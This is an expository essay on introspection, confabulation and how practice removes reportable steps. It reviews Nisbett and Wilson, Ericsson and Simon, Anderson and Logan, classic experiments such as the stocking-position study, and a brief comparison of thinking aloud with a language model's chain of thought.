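# Confabulated reasons and the limits of introspective access to practiced skills

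## What it means to report on one's own thinking

Suppose a driver with twenty years of practice brakes before a junction, a passenger asks why, and the driver answers at once that the light had started to change. This answer is a report on the driver's own thinking, and it makes two claims, that the driver saw the light and that seeing it caused the braking. Philosophers and psychologists discuss such claims as a matter of introspection, which *Introspection* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) describes as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states that, on the usual view, no one else can use. Researchers disagree about how much people can learn this way. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) casts doubt on whether people can observe the causes of their own judgments and choices, while *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) defends some kinds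 of report as sound evidence about thinking.

The driver's answer may be true, in that the light changed and the driver saw it and braked for that reason. It may also be false. Perhaps the driver was already braking because the car in front had slowed, and noticed the light half a second later. If the light was still green and the driver mistook low sun on the lens for amber, the answer is wrong about the light but correct about why the driver braked. Or the driver may have heard the question as a demand for justification, and offered a good reason for stopping there without meaning to say that it caused the braking. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, separates these possibilities for people who explain a consumer choice. The distinction matters for any experiment that scores people's stated reasons as right or wrong. Finally, the answer may be incomplete. The driver may have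 glanced in the mirror, judged the distance and decided against crossing on amber, and mentioned none of it.

### Contents, processes and the time of asking

A content report states what is in mind at a given moment. In an example from Ericsson and Simon, someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head will at some point be holding the number 315, which is 7 times 45, and can say so. A process report states how or why a result came about. The word "because" makes the driver's answer about the light a process report.

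People are often much better at reporting the results of their thinking than the process that produced them. Nisbett and Wilson borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. Most people can give their mother's maiden name immediately, but when asked how they came up with it, they can say only that it came to them. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson thought he could do better. He explained that he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was also his mother's maiden name. They replied that this was an intermediate result, and that he still could not say how he had come up with his uncle's name.

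The reply is fair, but it shows that the boundary is less clear than the two definitions suggest. A person who reports 315 and then 765 while multiplying is reporting only contents, yet tells a listener a good deal about how the answer arose. These reports don't give the listener the step between one content and the next. Adults who add 3 and 4 find 7 in memory, and on Ericsson and Simon's account they have nothing further in mind to describe.

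Even Nisbett and Wilson allow that people know many of the contents of their own minds, including what they are attending to, what they feel and intend, and what has happened to them in the past. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt built a method on this concession. Hurlburt (1990) explains in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy* that his subjects hear a beep and describe what they were experiencing at that moment. He does not ask them why they were having the experience or whether it was typical of them.

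Reports also differ in their timing. In a concurrent report, or thinking aloud, people say their thoughts while doing the task, without explaining them. A retrospective report comes after the task is finished, and this is the kind the passenger asks for. In commentary driving, drivers speak during the task, but they must call out every hazard they perceive. Ericsson and Simon put this in a separate class from plain thinking aloud because the driver has to keep checking whether each thought is about a hazard, which ordinary driving does not require.

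Retrospective reports vary in how directly they rest on memory of the event. A driver who describes one stop a few seconds afterwards can draw on fresh memory. If the question comes at the end of the day and is about how the driver generally decides when to brake, the driver may instead give a theory of braking, built from scattered remembered episodes or from what good drivers are supposed to do. The wording of the question also affects how strong the answer is as evidence. A driver can say yes to "did you see the light change?" without consulting any memory of the event. If the driver mentions the light unprompted while describing the approach to the junction, that is better evidence that the light played a part. Ericsson and Simon also rank the unprompted mention above the yes.

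Confabulation is a sincere but inaccurate account of why or how one did something. The term comes from neurology. According to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Korsakoff first described confabulation in patients with amnesia. Bortolotti gives the case of Henry, a man with memory impairments after frontal brain damage, who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for thirty years. When someone asked how he could have four children after so short a marriage, he said, falsely, that they were adopted. Henry had filled a gap with something plausible and believed it, and his claim about the adoption supported his claim about the marriage.

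Healthy people with intact memories can do something similar when they explain a choice. Some definitions of confabulation require such an explanation to be false. Bortolotti prefers to require only that it not be grounded in the relevant evidence, because a person with no access to the real cause may still name it by luck. She grants that most confabulations are also inaccurate, so the two definitions usually cover the same cases. But because some explanations are right by luck, accuracy alone cannot settle what a speaker knows.

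### Three questions to ask of any report

In discussions of verbal reports, "validity" often covers three different questions: whether having to report changed the task, whether the report is true, and whether it leaves steps out. A report can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Reactivity is a change in performance caused by having to report. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, count slowing alone as reactivity, but treat it as much less serious than a change in how people do the task. Reactivity is the easiest of the three to test, since an experimenter can have one group think aloud and another work in silence, then compare their accuracy and speed. It can arise even when people report afterwards, because those who know they will have to explain what they did may work more carefully, or memorize a few steps so they have something to say.

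Veridicality is agreement between a report and the process that took place. To test it, a researcher needs separate evidence about the process, such as a record of eye movements or an experimental manipulation that fixes the true cause in advance. Russo and colleagues consider the veridicality of a concurrent report nearly impossible to check without such evidence.

A report's completeness is the share of a person's actual steps that it mentions. Russo and colleagues count both omitting steps and reporting mental events that never occurred as forms of untruth, but regard invention as usually more serious. The two are worth distinguishing because listeners who know that a report has gaps can still use what it contains, whereas anyone who doesn't recognize an invented step will analyze it as if it were real.

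A truthful report can still interfere with the thinking it describes or leave part of it out. Someone adding aloud may state every running total truthfully and yet add worse for having to speak. Russo and colleagues found that when people added three three-digit numbers in their heads, those who thought aloud were 14 percentage points less accurate than those who worked in silence. Someone who recalls a maiden name and says "It just came to me" is probably telling the truth, and saying so doesn't disturb the recall, but the report leaves out whatever the memory search involved.

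Researchers can also measure these properties separately within a single study. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research*, a paper on thinking aloud, describes a study in which a computer logged the information people looked up while making judgments. Thinking aloud slowed them down, but it didn't change how much they looked up, the pattern of their search, or the accuracy of their judgments. Comparing the log with what the same people said tested whether their reports were complete, which a comparison with people who worked silently could not do.

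How much a complete report would have to contain is debatable. Hurlburt writes that his subjects may need up to thirty minutes to describe one second of experience, with images and words present at the same time, and he concludes that thinking aloud gives at best a thin account of a person's thinking. His evidence that so much is left out consists of further reports, so the same three questions apply to it. But he seems right that speech has limited capacity, since words come one at a time and the contents of a mind at a given moment may not all be in that form.

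### Why a correct answer does not prove access

Introspective access is knowledge of one's own mental process that does not rest on evidence an outside observer could also use. A correct report need not demonstrate such access. Anyone who knows the rules of the road and hears that a car stopped at a junction with traffic lights will guess that the light changed. The driver knows the rules too, and could have made the same guess without introspective access to what caused the stop. Nisbett and Wilson use this explanation, "I came to a stop because the light started to change", as an example of one that a culture supplies ready-made. They give a similar account of party-goers. A guest who says that he enjoyed the party because he liked the people may have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked only that his worst enemies were not there.

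Researchers can test for introspective access with an observer control, a comparison group that guesses people's reasons from outside. The experimenter first establishes what influenced the participants' behavior, usually by varying one feature of the situation and seeing whether the behavior changes. The participants then say what influenced them. Observers who were not there receive a description of the situation and say what they think would influence a person in it. On Nisbett and Wilson's criterion, the participants' reports are evidence of access only to the extent that they are more accurate than the observers' guesses.

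Suppose drivers correctly name what made them brake at a junction in 80 cases out of 100. If people who have only read about the junction also name the cause in 80 cases, the drivers' accuracy gives no reason to think they have introspective access to it. If the readers are right in only 55 cases, the difference of 25 needs explaining, and introspective access is one possible explanation.

A participant may explain their own behavior better than observers do because they have private knowledge of the contents of their mind. Nisbett and Wilson mention a man who knows from experience that he loathes being slapped on the back by strangers. He will explain his irritation better than an observer could, but he draws on his own history, and an observer who knew that history might do as well. Knowing what one was attending to or trying to do gives a similar advantage. So does belonging to the right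 group. An 18-year-old and a 40-year-old may hold different theories about how a loud band affects a party, and a 40-year-old who judges by his own tastes makes a poor control for the 18-year-old. A fair comparison therefore needs observers who share the participant's general beliefs and know the relevant background.

If outsiders identify the causes of participants' behavior as accurately as the participants do, the tie removes a reason for believing in introspective access. It doesn't show that there is no access, since two people can reach the same answer in different ways. The driver may have noticed the light and the decision to brake, while the reader inferred both. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs situations in which outsiders would not guess the true cause. If participants name it anyway, inference from common knowledge is a poor explanation of their success.

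Trained professionals such as stockbrokers may correctly describe how much weight they give to a company's earnings because someone taught them what weight to give. To test this, Nisbett and Wilson propose asking them for their weights before they have seen any of the cases, or asking what weights a colleague uses. If those answers predict a broker's decisions as well as the broker's own account of them does, the broker may only be recalling the rule they were taught.

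### What practice adds to the problem

A compiled skill is one so practiced that it runs without the intermediate steps a beginner holds in mind. A learner changing gear thinks of the clutch, then the lever, then the clutch again. After some years, the same person slows for a bend, finds the car in third, and cannot say when their hand moved. The name comes from computing, and Ericsson and Simon draw the comparison. A computer can interpret a program, reading and carrying out one instruction at a time, or it can first compile the program into a form it executes directly. The compiled version is faster, but its intermediate results can no longer be inspected as it runs.

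Even an honest driver with a good memory may struggle to explain how they just changed gear. They can easily recite the steps from their driving lessons, but those steps may accurately describe how a beginner changes gear without telling the passenger anything about how this driver did it. It is also harder to tell whether a short answer is incomplete. An expert can mention everything that came to mind and still leave out old steps that happen unnoticed, but the same answer is complete if practice has removed those steps altogether.

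### The same questions for a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. It adds one such fragment to the text, then repeats the calculation with the longer text until the answer is finished. Training on very large amounts of text sets the numbers, often many billions of them, that govern the calculation. To predict each fragment, the program also computes many temporary numbers, called internal activations. Many models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This passage serves as working space because the model uses everything already written to calculate what comes next.

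A model's chain of thought is much like thinking aloud, and an explanation requested after the answer is much like a retrospective report. Either is called faithful if the reasoning it states matches what produced the answer. The word "confabulation" fits models less easily because it implies sincerity, and it is unclear what sincerity would mean in a program. Researchers who study models have one advantage over those who study drivers, which is that they can rerun a model with a single detail of the question changed. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also record its activations, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes.

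## Theories of what can be reported and what practice removes

Researchers cannot record a person's thoughts the way they record a language model's activations, so psychologists who use what people say as evidence need a theory of how people come to say it. Ericsson and Simon compare this to weighing an object, which requires at least a rough theory of how the balance works.

A small problem in mental arithmetic is enough to compare the main theories. Someone working out 17 × 6 may add ten sixes (60) to seven sixes (42) to get 102. After meeting the problem often enough, the person answers 102 in one step. Asked how they did it, they may well give the same explanation both times.

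### Judging what is plausible

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people answer a "why" question by judging what would plausibly cause a response like theirs and naming the most plausible cause they can think of, rather than by looking back at what went on in their minds. People could have made the same judgment before the event, or about a stranger.

People get their ideas of what causes what from several sources. A culture has explicit rules, so a card player can say he played a trump because he was out of hearts. It also has unstated assumptions, such as that people like getting flowers. People also draw on experience, as when a golfer blames his bad mood on a poor round because he thinks he is always grouchy after one. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that such observations contribute much to people's ideas about causes. They cite experiments by the psychologists Chapman and Chapman, in which people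 missed strong regularities they had no reason to expect and saw expected ones that didn't exist. If nothing else suggests a cause, people look for one whose associations resemble those of the effect. Since people share many associations, they tend to settle on the same cause.

These judgments go wrong in predictable ways. Nisbett and Wilson liken them to a shortcut described by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in which people judge whether a man is a librarian by how well he fits their picture of one and ignore how few librarians there are. People who explain themselves this way overlook true causes that don't fit their idea of a likely cause. The insomniacs whom Storms and Nisbett interviewed blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their lost sleep and overlooked an overheated room or a cigarette before bed. People also easily miss the influence of things that didn't happen. If a colleague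 never says hello, a man may correctly sense that she dislikes him but attribute his impression to something she did say.

The same kind of judgment gives the right answer when the true cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. If a stranger hits a man, the man will say that this is why he dislikes the stranger, and he will be right. Nisbett and Wilson think people often apply a sound causal theory to a case it doesn't fit, and can't tell when they are doing so. They don't claim that most causal theories are false. They expect people's confidence to depend more on how plausible a cause seems than on whether it is the true one, and suggest testing whether people feel very sure about noticeable, plausible causes that had no effect. Ordinary life seldom corrects such errors. An insomniac who blames stress, and then sleeps soundly during an especially stressful week, can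 decide that the stress wore him out.

Nisbett and Wilson still accept that people can report the contents of their minds, including intermediate results. So even on their view, a person who has just worked out 17 × 6 step by step can truthfully report 60 and 42, but not how 10 and 6 yielded 60.

### What gets into short-term memory

Ericsson and Simon start from a division of memory that most theories of thinking shared at the time. Long-term memory holds most of what a person knows. Short-term memory holds the few things the person is attending to or has just attended to, perhaps four familiar items at a time, and new items can push out old ones. A person can report only what is in short-term memory or can be brought back there from long-term memory. Bringing a thought back may fail because storing a new combination of items in long-term memory takes about eight to ten seconds of processing,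 and many passing thoughts don't last that long.

Much mental work leaves only its result in short-term memory. Recognizing a familiar face may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and the person has no intermediate stages to describe. Recalling a well-known fact is similar. But when someone searches for a half-forgotten name by trying one association after another, each step takes at least several hundred milliseconds and may leave something to report. Ericsson and Simon expect short-term memory to represent thinking in steps no finer than about a second or two.

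The table applies this account to 17 × 6, following Ericsson and Simon's list for 17 × 45. They caution that the details depend on the person's method.

| Stage | In short-term memory | What thinking aloud would yield |
|---|---|---|
| Early attempt, reading the problem | 17, 6, "times" | "Seventeen times six" |
| Early attempt, taking ten sixes | 10, 6, "times", then 60 | "Ten sixes, sixty" |
| Early attempt, taking seven sixes | 60, 7, 6, "times", then 42 | "Seven sixes, forty-two" |
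| Early attempt, adding | 60, 42, "plus", then 102 | "A hundred and two" |
| After long practice | 17, 6, "times", then 102 | "A hundred and two" |

A beginner's short-term memory is full while they multiply 7 by 6, because they have to hold the 60 as well as the 7, the 6 and the intention to multiply. If people lose the 60 or stop talking, it is likely to happen at this step. Ericsson and Simon note that people tend to fall silent when a task becomes demanding.

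If a listener asks "How did you do it?" right after an early attempt, the solver can remember 60 and 42 and say that they added them. After long practice, the solver has no such numbers to remember and may instead answer from a general theory of how people do such problems. Ericsson and Simon add that people may do the problem again and describe that attempt. In either case, the solver may say "I added 60 and 42."

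Redoing the problem is especially misleading because the solver really does have 60 and 42 in mind when explaining how they got 102. They truthfully describe a calculation, but they did it after being asked for the explanation. If they sincerely say this is how they first got 102, they are confabulating. A solver who says "I just know it" avoids this mistake.

### Three levels of verbalization

Ericsson and Simon sort reports by how much work a person has to do between having a thought and saying it. In Level 1 verbalization, the thought is already in words, as when a solver says aloud the "sixty" they would otherwise have said silently. They predict that this changes neither the steps a person takes nor the speed. In Level 2, the person has to find words for a thought in some other form, such as a mental picture of 17 above 6 in a written column. This may slow the work and leave some thoughts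 unsaid, but the person should still take the same steps. Thinking aloud can involve either level.

Level 3 verbalization requires people to do something further with their thoughts, such as explaining them or selecting those of a certain kind. Suppose an experimenter asks a solver to explain why they split 17 into 10 and 7. The solver may have done it out of habit, and now has to think of a reason as well as solve the problem. Ericsson and Simon predict that such instructions can change how people do the task and can improve or worsen their performance. They expect the largest effects when the experimenter asks for information that would not otherwise have come to mind. The request should disrupt a solver much less if they were already considering different ways to split 17.

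The level of a report also affects how likely it is to be true. Someone who says or describes a thought they are having is reporting what they attend to, though they may leave things out. An explanation may go beyond anything they had in mind, and then its truth depends on how well they infer. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Duncker, who thought a record of thinking aloud "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". Its gaps are harder to interpret, because the person may never have attended to the missing step or may have been too busy to mention it. In a retrospective report, they may also have forgotten it.

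This scheme risks being circular. If people who merely think aloud start solving a problem differently, a defender of the model can say that the task must have forced them into Level 3. Ericsson and Simon suggest using such changes as clues to how people normally do a task, and they admit that they need a model to interpret the data that will test it. To make predictions that could fail, researchers have to decide which level a task involves before they compare people who think aloud with people who work silently.

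### How the model handles Nisbett and Wilson's cases

Ericsson and Simon point out that the contents Nisbett and Wilson say people can report are the same ones the model places in short-term memory. They also agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people in many of the experiments theorized about themselves, but disagree about what this shows about people's access to their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon think it may only mean that the experimenters asked for something participants couldn't remember or had no need to remember.

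Experimenters sometimes asked people to explain why they had acted differently from people in another group. No participant had made that comparison at the time, so none could remember the answer. They also asked how a person would have reacted to a story if a passage had been missing, a reaction nobody had had. In another case, an experimenter told people that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why they supposed they had. This gave them enough information to guess, which is easier than searching one's memory.

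The two accounts also differ on timing. Ericsson and Simon say that in most of the studies, the delay before the question was long enough for the relevant thoughts to leave short-term memory. Nisbett and Wilson say that in almost all of them, the question came immediately, often within seconds. Both could be right, since a few seconds of attending to something else can clear short-term memory. But the shorter the delay, the more likely it is that people could still retrieve what they had been thinking.

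This reply is strongest where a person attended to the true cause but the question didn't prompt them to recall it. It doesn't help where the person never attended to the cause, as when the order in which someone sees several objects affects which one they prefer. Ericsson and Simon's model also implies that such a person has no memory of the influence to report, so a better question would at most get them to say "I don't know." Ericsson and Simon concede that the existing studies recorded too little about what people had attended to, so they could only speculate about how many cases were of each kind.

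### Knowledge compilation

Ericsson and Simon explain the effects of practice mainly by comparing a skilled person to a compiled computer program. *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) gives a more detailed mechanism. In Anderson's theory, a learner starts with facts about a task, such as a rule in a textbook, and applies them with general problem-solving procedures. This is slow, and the learner has to keep the relevant facts in working memory, a small store much like short-term memory, so people often repeat the rule to themselves. With practice, they acquire if-then rules, called productions, that apply the knowledge directly. This process is called knowledge compilation, and it has two parts.

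Composition merges rules that regularly follow one another. Someone working out 17 × 6 might at first use one rule to multiply the ten, another to multiply the seven, and a third to add the results. Composition turns these into a single rule that does all three. If each round of merging leaves a fraction *a* of the rules, a task that began with *N* rules has *N* × *aⁿ* after *n* rounds. When rules merge in pairs, *a* is one half, and eight rules become one after three rounds. Working memory limits this merging, because the person must hold in mind everything a merged rule needs in order to apply.

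The merged rule still requires the solver to retrieve the facts that ten sixes are 60 and seven sixes are 42. Proceduralization removes this need by building the facts into the rule. In Anderson's example, a person starts with rules for dialing any telephone number by looking up its digits in memory. After dialing Mary often enough, the person has a rule to dial 432-2815 when the goal is to dial Mary's number. The counterpart in arithmetic would be a rule to answer 102 when the goal is to find 17 × 6.

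Anderson attributes the gain in speed to composition and the fading of self-reminders to proceduralization. It seems to follow that a half-practiced solver whose steps have merged but who still retrieves the two products could get faster while still saying "sixty" and "forty-two" aloud.

Anderson illustrates the change with a student learning to prove that two triangles are congruent. On the first problem that called for the side-angle-side rule, the student read the rule, lost track, read it again and matched one part at a time, with long pauses. After four more problems, he named the rule almost at once and didn't recite it. Anderson takes this as evidence that the student no longer brought its wording to mind. But the student also called his answer a guess, and he seems to have noticed that the exercises covered only two rules, so the answer had to be one of them, which may explain some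 of his speed.

Compilation doesn't necessarily erase the facts a learner started with. Some people can dial a number but can't say it, and Anderson suggests that they forgot it because they stopped using it for anything except dialing. They could relearn it by watching their own fingers, as any observer could.

### Instance theory

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) argues that practice replaces the beginner's method with memory. Each time people attend to a problem, they store a separate record of the encounter, whether or not they intend to learn from it. Attending to the same problem again makes them retrieve those records. A child first adds 3 and 4 by counting, which is slow but reliable. As the records build up, memory supplies the answer more often, until the child stops counting. Logan calls an answer automatic if it comes from memory, whether on the tenth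 trial or the ten-thousandth. The old method remains available, so adults can still add by counting.

Logan uses the theory to explain a familiar pattern, in which people gain a lot of speed early in practice and less and less later on. If *N* is the number of practice trials, the time a person takes is

*RT* = *a* + *b* × *N*⁻ᶜ

Here *a* is the shortest time the person can reach, *b* is how much slower they were at the start, and *c* is their rate of learning. If *a* is 0.5 seconds, *b* is 4 seconds and *c* is 0.5, the person takes 4.5 seconds on the first trial, 1.5 on the sixteenth and 1 on the sixty-fourth. Logan also predicts that the variation in a person's times will shrink at the same rate *c*.

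Later experiments supported the shift to memory more clearly than they supported this single curve. Rickard gave people made-up arithmetic problems and found that they had switched entirely to memory by about the sixtieth exposure to each. The curve fit the times for calculating and the times for remembering separately, but not all the times together. He concluded that the results did not support Logan's theory. Delaney, Reder and colleagues (1998), in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, likewise tie the curve to each strategy within a task. They add that new strategies in mental arithmetic often replace several intermediate steps with one retrieval from memory.

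Researchers also disagree about whether people calculate and search their memory at the same time or choose one at the outset. *The temporal dynamics of strategy execution in cognitive skill learning* introduces an experimental method for settling this by identifying the strategy a person used on every trial. The result would affect how to read a think-aloud record. If people do both at once, a solver might calculate as far as 60 and say so just before retrieving 102 from memory. "Sixty" would be a true content report, but a listener would be wrong to take it as a step toward the answer.

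*Motor control for instance* reports that researchers have since extended instance theory beyond arithmetic to reading and typing. The paper itself extends the theory to basic movements such as reaching with a hand.

### What an expert could truthfully say

Anderson and Logan would both expect someone with long practice at 17 × 6 to have 102 in mind and not the intermediate products, 60 and 42. They differ on which explanation the person could truthfully give. On Logan's theory, "I remembered it" is correct. On Anderson's, the answer came from a rule with 102 built into it, so the person didn't need to recall a separate fact and could truthfully say only that they saw the problem and 102 came to mind. People who say "I just know it" could mean either of these things, and probably don't know which.

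The theories' predictions differ more clearly on a new problem. Someone who has practiced 17 × 6 and now has to find 18 × 6 has no stored answer. Logan would expect them to go back to adding 60 and 48, and to be able to say so as they did it. On Anderson's theory, some of what they learned about splitting a number should carry over. They might still say "sixty" and "forty-eight", but they wouldn't need to remind themselves of the method.

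In *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) had people memorize eight examples, each of a different rule, and practice extending the rules to new examples over four or five days. Every rule worked in both directions, but people gradually became better at using it in the direction they had practiced. Knowing the rule as a fact would help equally in both directions, so the result fits the idea that practice builds procedures for a particular use.

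The theories don't settle whether people still go through some of the old steps without noticing. People often learn to pair two items by using a thought that links them, and after practice some say the answer comes to them directly. Rickard and Bajic (2003) point out that such statements don't necessarily show that the link is gone. Similarly, a solver might pass through 60 and 42 too quickly to notice them.

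### What the theories jointly predict

Together, these theories predict that practice will reduce content reports but not necessarily process reports. Content reports draw on short-term memory, and Ericsson and Simon, Anderson, and Logan all give reasons to expect intermediate results to disappear from it with practice. Practiced people should therefore have fewer of these results to mention while thinking aloud. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, process reports draw on general ideas about how such things come about, which practice need not change. People should therefore still be able to explain a method long after they have stopped using it.

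People may not volunteer an explanation. Nisbett and Wilson observe that people readily explain their social behavior but are usually stumped by questions about their own perception and memory. Many practiced solvers who get 102 from memory will say only that it came to them. The prediction is that they can still describe a method if asked a question that calls for one, such as "How did you do it?"

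If highly practiced people still named intermediate results as often as beginners, and were really using them, that would count against the prediction. Their spoken reports alone would not show this, because having to talk may send someone back to an old method. Researchers would also need to time the same people working in silence. Ericsson and Simon say that automation typically makes a process about ten times faster, so people who have not sped up are probably still calculating. Researchers would also have to identify the strategy on each trial, since a person may calculate on one and remember the answer on the next.

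The claim about process reports would fail if people lost the ability to describe a method as they lost its intermediate results. Nisbett and Wilson would face a different problem if practiced people could accurately describe how practice had changed their method, including details that observers with the same training could not guess. That would suggest they had access to the process and were not relying on a shared theory of it.

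Ericsson and Simon also predict that people thinking aloud during a highly practiced task will say little, but will do the task no differently and no more slowly. Explaining the task should be more disruptive, because it makes people think through what they would normally recognize. If experiments showed that plain thinking aloud disrupted a practiced skill as much as explaining it, the distinction between levels would be of little use for judging experts' reports.

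## Experiments in which the experimenter knows the cause

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain themselves by judging which causes are plausible. This theory is easiest to test when the true cause is implausible. To be sure of the true cause, an experimenter usually introduces it, for instance by giving only one group a hint or an extra sentence in a file, and then checks whether people mention it. Sher and Winkielman (2014) note that such a study is only as convincing as its measure of what people know about their own thinking, and many objections to these experiments concern that measure.

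### Hints, stockings and detergents

Nisbett and Wilson's oldest example is an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory full of poles, clamps and pliers, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found three solutions, such as lengthening a cord with an extension cord, but each time Maier told them to do it a different way. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

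Maier immediately asked them how they had got the idea. Some said that it had just dawned on them, or that it was the only thing left to try. A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord, and there is reason to doubt that even they had noticed its effect. Maier had shown that another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, didn't help people solve the problem. When he gave some people this useless hint before the useful one, all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the other had played any part. The professor's content report may still be true. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he may have pictured the monkeys and that the picture may even have helped him, but it doesn't explain what made him think of swinging.

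Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study was originally meant to test whether the smell of clothes affects how people rate them. Smell had no effect, but position did. In a shop, under the guise of a consumer survey, they showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked why, no one mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. In a companion study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and also favored the one on the right.

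In another experiment, 81 students memorized a list of word pairs and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Eight of the pairs were chosen to suggest particular answers, as "ocean-moon" was for the brand Tide. On average, these pairs doubled the frequency of the suggested answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one when asked why they had given an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, their mother used it, or they liked the box. About a third said the pairs had probably had an effect, but only when the experimenter asked about them.

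People also reported being influenced by things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib had no detectable effect on how moved readers said they were, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Other students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. They rated the film no lower than other viewers did, though 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. In both cases, the experimenter pointed out the possible influence and asked about it.

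In a 1978 report on four experiments of this design, Wilson and Nisbett concluded that people's reports may be of little use as a guide to what influenced them. That conclusion fits these results, but we can't infer from them how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about which influences would matter were no better than the participants' reports.

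### When observers give the same answers

Some of these experiments also had an observer control. In a series by the psychologists Latané and Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. Participants persistently denied that the others had influenced them. People who only heard the experiments described also expected bystanders to make no difference.

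Nisbett and Bellows (1977) built an experiment around this comparison. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis center. Versions of the file differed in whether they described her as attractive, gave her excellent academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The experimenters combined these five factors in all possible ways so they could work out the average effect of each. The women then rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected each rating. The observers, who saw no file, answered one-line questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

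The table shows how closely the participants' reports agreed with the true effects and with the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement in pattern, and 0 means none.

| Judgment of the applicant | Reports and true effects | Reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How likable | −.31 | .89 |
| How sympathetic to clients | .14 | .84 |
| How flexible | .11 | .77 |
| How intelligent | .94 | .99 |

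The participants were right only about intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted this, because people share clear ideas about what should count as evidence of intelligence but much vaguer ones about what makes someone likable. The observers' guesses about intelligence were just as accurate, at .98, so even the participants' accurate reports were not evidence that they knew something an outsider didn't.

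In *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, Beauvois and Cambon (1997) repeated part of this experiment with 96 business students and three of the factors. They told half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant, as a personnel director would, and the other half to memorize as many details as they could. The impression group's reports correlated weakly with the true effects (.25), while the memorizing group's correlated almost perfectly (.97).

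The two groups gave very similar reports (.85), but the true effects on their judgments differed. The impression group tended to mark down an applicant who had been in a car accident, whereas the memorizers thought she would be more sensitive to other people's problems, as most people would expect. Beauvois and Cambon conclude that the memorizers, who had formed no impression while reading, used common ideas about what matters when they had to judge. Their reports were accurate because they described the same common ideas, which need not mean that memorizing had given them access to the causes of their judgments. The memorizers may also have recalled the facts more easily, but that alone wouldn't explain why the impression group gave such similar reports about judgments it had made differently.

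### What averages hide

Smith and Miller (1978) argue in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* that several of Nisbett's studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalyzed Nisbett and Bellows's data and found what they regard as clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes.

The original correlations have two weaknesses. Each rests on only five pairs of numbers, one per factor. With so few pairs, a correlation has to exceed about .88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and two of the four correlations between participants and observers fall short of that. The numbers are also group averages. Suppose the spilled coffee makes one reader like the applicant two points more and another two points less, and both say so. The average effect and the average report are both zero, so an observer who guesses that coffee makes no difference matches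 the average but is wrong about both readers. Since each reader saw only one version of the file, the experimenters couldn't know how the coffee had affected any individual reader.

The detergent experiment has the same problem. If 20 in 100 students who learned "ocean-moon" answered "Tide", about 10 of them would have said it anyway, so some of those who cited their mother's laundry may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson tried to allow for this by dividing the number of students who said a word pair had influenced them by the estimated number it had influenced, but this ratio doesn't identify which students were right. It ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight target words. For some words nobody reported a real influence, and for others far more students claimed one than had probably been affected.

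Sometimes the experimenter knows the cause but not how it worked. Nisbett and Schachter gave people a dummy pill and told them it would cause palpitations and trembling hands. They then accepted four times as much electric current as people who had no pill to blame for such symptoms. The experimenters' explanation was that they had attributed their symptoms to the pill, but only 3 of the 12 people interviewed said so. A reader commenting on Yvain's *the limits of introspection*, a blog post about these experiments, asked whether the few who noticed such an influence could account for the whole difference between groups. If the other nine had accepted no more current than the comparison group, each of the three would have had to accept about 13 times as much. That seems unlikely, but the group figure alone doesn't rule it out.

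Smith and Miller object that if people can report their thoughts, the nine denials count against the experimenters' explanation, and that Nisbett and Wilson's thesis conveniently protects that explanation. Nisbett and Wilson reply that the intermediate thoughts don't matter, because something about the instructions made people accept more current, and people didn't mention the instructions. This reply supports the claim that people failed to report the cause, but it gives up the claim that they were wrong about what they had been thinking.

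Smith and Miller also complain that no evidence could prove Nisbett and Wilson wrong. The observer control was supposed to make such evidence possible. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) reports that participants did better than observers in several later studies, including work by Wright and Rip and by Gavanski and Hoffman. But Nisbett and Wilson can attribute any such advantage to knowledge of mental contents, so the complaint is partly justified. Unless someone specifies in advance which successes would count as access to process, the disagreement is about how to describe the result.

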